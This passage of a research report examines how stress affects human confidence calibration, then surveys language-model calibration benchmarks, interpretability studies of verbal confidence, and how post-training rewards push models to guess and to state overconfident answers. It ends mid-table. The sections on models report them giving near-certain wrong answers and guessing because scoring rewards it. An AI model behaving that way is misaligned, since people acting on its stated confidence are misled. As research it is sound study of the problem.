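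This is the best evidence that part of the stress response can itself harm discrimination, but it has weaknesses. The hydrocortisone group was better at the task itself in the second block, and a rise in $d'$ lowers the ratio unless meta-$d'$ rises with it. That probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers adjusted for skill and also found lower efficiency in the first and third blocks, where skill didn't differ significantly. The experimenter knew which men had taken the hormone, though not what the study was testing. The capsule also supplied only one hormone, without the adrenaline or frightening thoughts that come with a real threat. Reyes and colleagues mention a drug study in which blocking noradrenaline, a different stress hormone, improved people's judgment of their own answers.

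### Stress that people can feel

In *Hot metacognition*, Smith, Bisby and colleagues (2024) tested the memory of 27 volunteers, all but one of them women, before and after a stressful experience. The volunteers studied pairs of pictures and later said whether they had seen a given picture before, then rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They first did this at home. Within a week they came to a hospital research centre, where for 12 minutes they alternated between holding a hand in ice water and doing mental arithmetic while an assessor criticised them. Then they repeated the memory test with new pictures.

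Average confidence was 2.63 before the stress and 2.64 after it, and neither memory nor metacognitive efficiency changed measurably. The plausible changes in efficiency ranged widely in both directions, so a study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

People who found the procedure more stressful, painful and unpleasant had lower efficiency afterwards. When Smith and colleagues looked at the three ratings separately, only unpleasantness was clearly linked to lower efficiency. The direction of influence isn't clear, since people who are poor judges of their own memory might also react more strongly to criticism and ice water. In the capsule experiment, by contrast, efficiency fell although the men felt no more stressed. Both effects could be real, but neither experiment replicates the other. In a separate online test, 36 people with intrusive memories of a past trauma were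 as confident as 44 others and judged their own answers about as well.

A much larger experiment could be read as showing that stress lowers confidence in younger adults. In *Acute stress impairs visual narrative comprehension in younger but not older adults*, Varkentin, Brich and colleagues (2026) stressed people online with about six minutes of timed puzzles, discouraging feedback and unflattering comparisons. Participants then judged whether a picture was the missing middle of a three-part story. Among 203 younger adults, accuracy was 92% after the stress and 95% without it, and the stressed group had a slightly lower confidence score. Among 212 older adults, stress affected neither accuracy nor confidence.

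But the confidence score also depends on whether the answer was right. Wrong answers score from 1 to 6 and right ones from 7 to 12, so a typical right answer might score 11 and a doubtful wrong one 3 or 4. Three more wrong answers in a hundred would lower the average by about 0.2, even if nobody felt less sure. The actual drop was 0.23, from 10.87 to 10.64. In a second statistical analysis, Varkentin and colleagues also found the evidence for and against a difference evenly balanced. The experiment shows that mild stress can make younger adults somewhat less accurate, but it provides little evidence about how stress affects confidence.

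Even a real drop in confidence wouldn't guarantee better calibration. In *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, Sidi, Morsanyi and Ackerman (2026) gave 209 people Sudoku puzzles in which they had to find a single digit. People with more math anxiety solved fewer puzzles and were less confident, but they were also more overconfident, because their confidence wasn't low enough to match their results. When another 200 people did the same puzzles with letters in place of digits, the link between anxiety and overconfidence disappeared. Math anxiety is a lasting trait rather than temporary stress, and the study shows only a correlation, but it suggests that an anxious adviser can sound hesitant and still be overconfident.

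### Working against the clock

A deadline needn't harm calibration if confidence falls as much as accuracy. The two fell by roughly the same amount in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023), which gave 18 pattern puzzles from an intelligence test to three groups of about 100 people, with either no time limit, 20 minutes or 10 minutes. Twenty minutes was plenty, since people without a limit took about 12 on average. Even so, people who could see a clock hurried and got fewer puzzles right. The 10-minute group hurried more than they had to, finishing with about a fifth of their time left on average.

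Confidence fell along with accuracy. Compared with no limit, the 10-minute limit lowered accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations and confidence by 0.69. These units don't tell us whether both fell by the same number of percentage points, but people clearly noticed that they were doing worse. They could also still tell their good answers from their bad ones. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.47 with no limit, 0.44 with 20 minutes and 0.43 with 10, and by Gonthier's calculation the data were about 15 times likelier if the limit had no effect on it. (Gonthier calls this correlation calibration, but in the terms used here it measures discrimination.)

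In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), people who looked up answers to clinical questions were less accurate, less confident and more stressed under heavy time pressure. Easing the pressure from high to low raised their average confidence by 46%.

Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012), in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, tested confidence under conditions closer to those of an emergency. They reproduced the vital signs of 25 patients from a British hospital's emergency admissions on a computerised patient simulator in a mock admission room. For each case, 34 experienced nurses and 63 nursing students judged whether the patient was at risk of a critical event, such as a cardiac arrest, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Participants had 20 seconds for each of the first 12 cases and no time limit for the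 other 13.

The time limit had no significant overall effect on accuracy or confidence, but it raised confidence on easy cases and lowered it on hard ones. Because the nurses were wrong more often on the hard cases, this shift should, if anything, have made their confidence a better guide to their errors. Stress seemed to do the opposite in the cortisol experiments. However, the timed cases always came first, so practice might explain the shift, as might some difference between the two sets of cases.

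Experience affected confidence more than time pressure did. Experienced nurses and students were both right about 74% of the time, but the experienced nurses averaged 80% confidence and the students 73%. The experienced nurses were overconfident by 6.6 points, and the students were underconfident by about one. A hospital that lets the most confident person decide would tend to choose experienced nurses, even though they were no more likely to be right in this test.

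### After an interrogation

Military survival schools come closest to the stress of a real crisis. *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013) describes a US Navy course in which trainees spend four days evading capture and three in a mock prison camp. An instructor interrogates each trainee alone for about half an hour and may slap them, punch them in the abdomen or slam them into a wall. Trainees' stress hormones rise higher than those of people making their first skydive or first night landing on an aircraft carrier.

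In *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004) tested 509 military personnel after mock interrogations of this kind. A day later, the trainees tried to pick out people from the camp. In a live line-up, 30% of the high-stress group chose correctly, compared with 62% of the low-stress group, CBS News reported. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource*, confidence was unrelated to accuracy, and officers who were absolutely positive were no more likely to be right than those with some doubt.

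If confidence carried no information about accuracy, discrimination was about 0.5, lower than in any of the cortisol groups. Stress may not be the reason, because confidence might have predicted accuracy just as poorly after the milder interrogation. The drop in accuracy is still worrying, because a witness whose chance of being right falls from 62% to 30% must become far less confident to remain calibrated. Stress can therefore produce overconfidence without raising confidence.

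The later survival-school study suggests that people don't always decline to choose when they should. Morgan and his co-authors showed 158 trainees nine photographs, none of their interrogator. The trainees knew he might not be there and that they could answer "not present" or "I don't remember", but 53% picked someone anyway. Among trainees who had been handed a misleading photograph in their cells, 91% picked a wrong man, usually the one in that photograph. The researchers didn't ask how confident the trainees were, so some of these choices may have been guesses. They also had no low-stress group for comparison.

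In two laboratory experiments reported in *Elevated stress impairs the accuracy of eyewitness memory* (2021), Cormia, Abed and Pezdek paired each face that people studied with an image chosen to cause either more or less stress. People recognised faces less accurately in the high-stress condition, but when they were highly confident that they had seen a face before, they were right about equally often in both conditions. This is evidence against blurred discrimination, although an image on a screen is a far milder stressor than an interrogation. *Correcting myths about stress and memory* (2023), a commentary on the wider research, concludes that stress during an event may impair later memory, improve it or make no reliable difference, depending on circumstances that researchers don't yet understand well.

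Witness studies also differ from the cortisol experiments in their timing. The witnesses went through the stress first and gave their judgments after it was over. In the capsule experiment, the hormone was active while the men were judging their own answers. An adviser in a crisis must both take in the evidence and say how sure she is while under stress.

Evidence from ordinary medical work is thin. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* (2016) covers 55 cases diagnosed by medical residents. Their confidence averaged 8.50 in the 8 cases where they felt stressed and 8.51 in the others. It was slightly but not significantly higher in the 11 cases where they felt short of time. With only 8 stressed cases, the study could detect only a very large change. Average confidence would also stay level if stress harmed only discrimination.

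The evidence that pressure makes people's confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy comes mainly from three experiments with 100 volunteers in all, and in one of them the group as a whole showed no change. None of the volunteers had to answer for a mistake, so we can't tell from these experiments whether an intelligence analyst would become more cautious in an emergency or fall back on intuition. But the results do suggest that an organisation should score the judgments its advisers make under pressure separately, and see whether more of the errors are among the answers they were sure of. Checking only whether advisers sound surer than usual could miss the problem entirely.

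## How well calibrated are language models?

Some recent language models state their confidence about as accurately as a human volunteer who took the same test, while others are badly overconfident. In a 2026 comparison of 15 models, the best ones were off by about 7 percentage points on average. When another leading model estimated its chances of solving open problems in mathematics, it was overconfident by 51 points. Nobody told the models in these tests that lives were at stake or that time was short. The tests touch on only one feature of a crisis, unfamiliarity, since some questions were far outside anything the models could have learned.

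### Two hundred private questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which were kept private so that no model could have been trained on them. For each question, the model picked one of four options and gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, that its choice was right.

The questions were of four kinds, with 50 of each. The first kind required picturing physical events, for example to work out where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. The second required precise arithmetic, and the third required an exact word from a well-known book. The fourth was about details that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day.

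Someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence every time has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse. The table shows six of the models and the volunteer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
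| GPT-5 (standard setting) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, and give that title to Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence about this pair is thin. Their Brier scores are the same to three decimal places, and the difference in ECE is smaller than the variation between Gemini's own runs. (A smoothed version of ECE does show a wider gap, 0.059 against 0.115.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make the general point better. Both were right 69% of the time, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was twice as large for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

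Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test and by far the worst calibrated. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and the confident answers were not much more likely to be right than the others. Size predicted calibration better than age did, since the larger model in each generation had the lower (better) Brier score. More reasoning before the answer improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but the high setting brought no further gain, with a score of 0.121.

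On the unknowable questions, the better models usually treated their answers as guesses and gave 25% confidence. They were right considerably more often than that, so they were underconfident. The options may have given something away, since some colours are likelier than others for a kiosk. It is reassuring that these models admit ignorance, but ignorance is easier to spot in a question about a kiosk than in an alarm from a new type of sensor, which may look just like an ordinary one.

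The comparison with people includes only one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores 0.002 better than the volunteer's, a negligible difference. The volunteer had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than any of the models, even though the models had no time limit.

### How often models guess

Models released since then appear in a different test, run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original version, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model may decline to answer. The firm publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows:

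$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Leading models differ greatly. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's models had improved sharply before that. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

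A guessing rate doesn't measure calibration, because the test doesn't record how confident the model is. A model that is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But if it answers every question, all its misses are wrong answers rather than declined questions, so its guessing rate is 100%. Answering everything also scores better than declining everything, by 20 points to 0, because the benchmark's main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

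The guessing rate can also mislead readers about how often a model is wrong. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong answers and 2 refusals has a guessing rate of 80%. A model with 40 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 48 refusals has a rate of 20%, although it made more errors.

Someone who relies on a model's answers needs to know how many of them are right. The published scores allow a rough calculation for three models:

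| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most right answers, but about a fifth of its full answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon was rarely wrong, but left half the questions without a full answer. These results don't show whether either model, if asked, would have expressed less confidence in its wrong answers. A commander would need to know this, because an answer given with a low probability can still be useful.

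### Forecasts of real events

Crisis advisers often have to forecast events, and the best AI systems are now close to the best people at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built on language models, by 0.26 points per question. That margin could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled humans on its benchmark.

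These overall scores don't separate calibration from discrimination. A bot could match a professional's score by knowing more, even if it were overconfident. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports more direct evidence on calibration. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, the events happened less often than leading models' probabilities implied. Friedman's officials and the American intelligence reports of 2012 to 2014 also gave probabilities that were too high.

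The survey adds that models which reason at length before answering had a larger ECE on these questions, and attributes this to long deliberation raising confidence without adding evidence. Extra reasoning did not have this effect on GPT-5 in the multiple-choice test, where ECE stayed between 0.067 and 0.078 at all three settings. The type of question may explain the difference, since reasoning can settle arithmetic but can't reveal whether a government will fall next month. Advisers face many questions about future events like this early in a crisis. The survey also reports that models revise their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when they see evidence from after their training. A well-calibrated first forecast could therefore become outdated as news comes in.

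Models can also forecast their own success, though one greatly overestimated it. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%.

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
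| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by estimating 50% every time. Applying Murphy's decomposition to the five groups gives a reliability penalty of about 0.27, so miscalibration accounts for most of the score. The estimates were still informative, since a conjecture that the model resolved had a higher estimate than one that it didn't about 71% of the time. Someone with a record of earlier attempts could have cut every estimate drastically and still used the ranking to decide which problems to try first. At every level, the estimates would have badly misled someone without such a record, because the model gave every conjecture at least a 50% chance.

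Open conjectures are among the least familiar problems, but mathematicians had presumably tried and failed to solve many of these, which is a reason for low confidence. The model's confidence doesn't seem to have reflected those failures enough.

### What a stated probability reflects

When a model says it is 90% sure, the number might come about in two ways. The model might work it out only when someone asks, by going back over the question and answer. Or it might form an estimate while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these explanations mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and also on Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small 24B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

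Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can alter while the model runs. Kumaran and colleagues took the typical difference between activations for confident and doubtful answers and added it at chosen points in the text. The most informative point was the line break straight after the answer. A model can't look ahead to the place where it must give a rating, but altering the activations at the line break still pushed the later rating up or down. The same change had no effect one token further on.

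The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a doubtful answer into the processing of a confident one. Stated confidence fell more than when they copied from another confident answer, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The model had evidently stored an estimate of its confidence before it had to state one. That estimate may not be the only source of the rating, because when the researchers scrambled the answer and then restored only the line-break activations, they recovered only part of the original confidence.

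An estimate a model forms early could still have little to do with whether the model's answer is right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied this in three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured how often a model got each question right over 50 attempts, then fitted a linear formula that predicted this rate from the model's activations. In the base version of Qwen, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured rates, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence. A second formula predicted the confidence the model would state.

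Each formula corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. The cosine between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have good information about their own accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence.

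The angle alone is weak evidence for this. Quantities plotted on perpendicular axes can still be correlated, as height and weight are, and two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar's intervention is stronger evidence. They read the accuracy estimate from the activations and pushed stated confidence towards it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

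The results also depended on what they asked the model to do. When a model only rated its chance of answering correctly, the two directions were partly aligned by a second measure, with a cosine of up to 0.26, but the cosine fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply. It may therefore be a bad idea to ask small models for both at once. The large models in the 200-question test also had to give both at once, and the best of them did well.

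Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests what stated confidence may be measuring instead. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to an imaginary user or to say "I don't know". The model didn't know about this second step when it gave the rating. Kumaran then compared how well the rating predicted two things, whether the answer was right and whether the model would stand by it:

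$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Four of the models answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Across these models and two sets of questions, the median gap was 0.20 for confidence stated in numbers, 0.13 for confidence stated in words and only 0.02 for token probability. Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than correctness in four models that reason first: Gemini Flash 3 preview, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode.

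Such a gap can arise even if a model's confidence is only a rough estimate of whether its answer is right. If the model keeps an answer whenever its confidence is high enough, confidence will predict that decision better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to useless for predicting whether the answer was right.

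In the earlier experiment on Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence also contained information that token probabilities did not, which Kumaran and colleagues interpreted as a richer evaluation of the answer. The later results suggest that much of this information is instead the model's readiness to stand by its answer. That readiness is still related to correctness, because every model declined more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But if a model tells a commander it is 90% confident that an alarm is real, the figure may be a better guide to whether the model would back down than to whether the alarm is real.

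### Choosing between the signals

Token probability usually predicts correctness better than stated confidence when answers are short and the model doesn't reason first. In Kumaran's multiple-choice tests, token probability had an AUROC for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number. The difference can be larger in small models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B answered 1,000 trivia questions. It stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of cases and was right in 57%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, while a measure of how widely it spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701. However, many companies don't let outsiders see their models' token probabilities.

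Repeated sampling needs no such access, but it takes several times as much computation because the model must answer each question many times. It works well when the model's guesses differ from one sample to the next. In the comparison by Matta and colleagues, agreement among replies had by far the smallest calibration error of the three signals.

Cacioli reports a near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but it is based on how many of the ten answers were correct, so calculating it requires the answer key. In a separate set of 2,000 questions, the model got all ten samples right or all ten wrong on 85% of the questions. Without the key, an operator could detect ten wrong answers only if they differed from one another, but a model that has learned a falsehood tends to repeat it.

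Stated confidence is the easiest of the three to obtain, and in some large models it is already quite well calibrated. But ordinary users often see it as a phrase such as "very likely", and good calibration can be lost in the wording. If people read a model's phrases as differently as experienced analysts read those in the American intelligence reports, they would form very different ideas of the risk, even if the model had a well-calibrated number behind each phrase. Asking the model for the number avoids this problem but doesn't make the number more accurate.

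## How does post-training change a model's calibration?

Post-training often makes language models overconfident, but it can also improve their calibration, depending largely on what developers reward. The usual methods reward answers that people like or that prove correct, regardless of how confident the model is. When researchers also rewarded accurate confidence, calibration improved greatly and accuracy barely changed. Most of the evidence comes from small open models answering trivia, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. None of these tests involved danger or an emergency, but any model a crisis team consults will already have been post-trained.

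### Findings from 2022 and 2023

The belief that post-training harms calibration goes back to models much weaker than today's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites several papers for the view that base models have well-calibrated token probabilities and that post-training worsens their calibration. One of these papers, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), measured confidence by the true-or-false token probability.

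OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included a before-and-after comparison, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It plots token probability against accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. (In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well.)

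In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that the confidence stated by models trained on human preferences was often better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. A developer who looked only at token probabilities would have underestimated how trustworthy these models were.

### Six newer models, before and after

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense repeated the comparison on six newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the base and post-trained versions of each model on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Average accuracy was 68% for the base versions and 73% for the post-trained ones, but the average ECE of the token probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22. ECE rose much less in the largest Llama model (from 0.06 to 0.11) than in the smallest Gemma model (from 0.06 to 0.42).

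Post-trained models normally work in a chat format, with markers that show which text came from the user and which from the model. The researchers suspected that this format might have caused the increase in calibration error, so they also tested the post-trained models without it. The average ECE was still 0.19, so most of the increase came from the training itself.

When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base versions and 0.61 for the post-trained ones. So the claim that base models are well calibrated applies to their token probabilities, not to the confidence they state. These results also seem to contradict Tian and colleagues, since stated confidence was far worse calibrated than token probabilities. But the test was unusually hard on stated confidence, because the researchers asked about all four options in turn. Three of the options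 were wrong, so a model that tended to endorse whatever option it saw would do very badly.

### Higher confidence in its own answers

The researchers also placed the same answer to the same question in either the model's part of the chat or the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by an average of 16 percentage points for the true-or-false token probability, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged 135% to 243%, depending on the measure, when the options came from the user, and 198% to 315% when they appeared to come from the model.

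Sycophancy, models' known tendency to agree with users, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. The experiment shows that the label alone can raise confidence, but it doesn't quite establish their explanation, because the researchers inserted the answers themselves, including some that the model would never have chosen.

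This suggests that an operator could improve calibration by pasting a model's answer into a new conversation, as if a user had proposed it, and asking how likely it is to be right. In the multiple-choice test, this kind of reframing lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure. GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, showed the same bias, with confidence 8 to 22 points higher in answers that appeared to be its own. A control room could try this without access to the model's internals, though a second request takes time.

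### Why base models start out calibrated

Kalai and colleagues attribute the calibration of base models to their training. A model that gives probability $\hat{p}$ to the text that comes next incurs a penalty of $-\log \hat{p}$, which is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. If a phrase ends in a certain word 70% of the time, the model minimizes its average penalty by giving that word a probability of 70%. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model gave too much probability overall to the texts it rated as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty. Training should therefore remove most of that error.

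Their argument covers a weaker kind of calibration than ECE measures, and it concerns which text comes next rather than which claims are true. They also show that this kind of calibration leads to errors on facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern and so can only be memorised. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there just once, a calibrated base model should state at least 20% of birthdays wrongly. A model can avoid such errors by saying "I don't know", and post-training is partly meant to teach it to do so. Developers therefore have good reason to change a base model's probabilities, but their methods often change them in the wrong way.

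### Learning what people prefer

Some of these methods rely on human preferences. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two replies people will like better. They then train the main model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Leng and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are right. Suppose one reply is "the alarm is real" and another is "the alarm is probably real, but the sensor is new". If the reward model gives the first a higher score, the main model learns to leave out the warning about the sensor.

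Xiao and colleagues (2025) blame overconfidence after post-training on what they call preference collapse. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, a model trained to please as many people as possible will give the first answer every time, so that answer's token probability approaches 100%. The evidence for the answer hasn't changed, and the other answer may be the right one.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, point to a similar problem in direct preference optimisation, a popular method that needs no reward model. For each pair of replies, the training penalty and its slope are

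$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) < 0.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far training has raised the log probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The slope is always negative, so increasing $\Delta$ always reduces the penalty, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Training keeps pushing $\Delta$ up even when both replies are about a person the model knows nothing about.

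The formula alone doesn't prove that a model will become overconfident about questions outside its training. To test this, Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model produced by each stage of post-training. Huang's team asked each of these models 22,267 trivia questions and counted the answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

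| Version | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After example answers | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After human preferences | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After rewards for correct results | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

After post-training, the model gave wrong answers with near certainty almost 14 times as often. Much of this increase came from the model giving four times as many near-certain answers overall, most of them right. But if token probability is a fair measure of confidence, no more than 5% of these answers should have been wrong. The base model met that standard, while the post-trained model was wrong more than twice as often as it should have been.

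Huang and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of five models and report that near-certain errors became 10 to 35 times as common. These figures deserve caution because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One table lists 97 such errors for the base version of Mistral 7B, and another lists 63. The tables also differ on whether post-training made the models more or less accurate. Near-certain errors rise in every table, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

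Repeating a question might not expose these errors. When the researchers asked post-trained models the same question ten times, the models repeated the same false answer in 68% of the near-certain cases. A measure of agreement among replies had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones, which is close to chance. Matta and colleagues' favourable results for agreement concerned calibration error rather than discrimination, so an operator would need to test agreement on the model in use.

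Telling a model to say "I don't know" when unsure also did little to help. In one Llama model, this removed 6% of the near-certain errors but also 35% of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues had more success changing the training to limit how far the gap between replies can widen. After eight passes through the preference data, Mistral 7B made 2,409 near-certain errors with the standard method and 1,559 with the limit. Even with the limit, its ECE rose from 0.28 after the first pass to 0.33 after the eighth.

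### Rewarding guesses

Like preferences, test scoring can harm calibration. Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is then always the better policy, since a guess with even a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined use this scoring. The tenth uses a scale from 1 to 10, but may still give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer that contains errors. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

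As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. With a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, which subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right, in effect sets the threshold at 50%. A crisis team could choose its own threshold according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

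The incentive to guess explains why models answer questions they should decline, but it doesn't fully explain overconfidence, because a student who guesses in an exam can still admit to being only 30% sure. The reason models don't learn to make such admissions lies in how the reward treats stated confidence.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Suppose a model gives an answer that has a chance $p$ of being right, and states a confidence of $q$. If the developer pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

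$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p.$$

The reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence $q$. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets the same expected reward whether it claims to be 60% or 100% sure, so this reward doesn't train it to state its confidence accurately.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. The expected reward becomes

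$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best choice is $q = p$, which makes the second term zero and leaves $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 at a stated confidence of 60% but only 0.20 at 100%. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the developer rewarded only calibration, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried a calibration-only reward, accuracy fell to zero.

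The choice of penalty also matters. The logarithmic penalty is a proper scoring rule too, but it has no upper limit. With it, a model that gives an answer with a 25% chance of being right, and honestly reports 25% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.31. A deliberate error at 0% confidence gets zero, which is better. The researchers tested this in a five-option guessing game with very little evidence. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty nearly always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, while the one trained with the squared penalty kept trying and was right 34% of the time. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic version did not fall into giving invalid answers.

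The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. Some versions trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require information from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions. Other versions trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives each version's results on the kind of question it trained on. ECE and AUROC are calculated from stated confidence.

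| | Factual: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Maths: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
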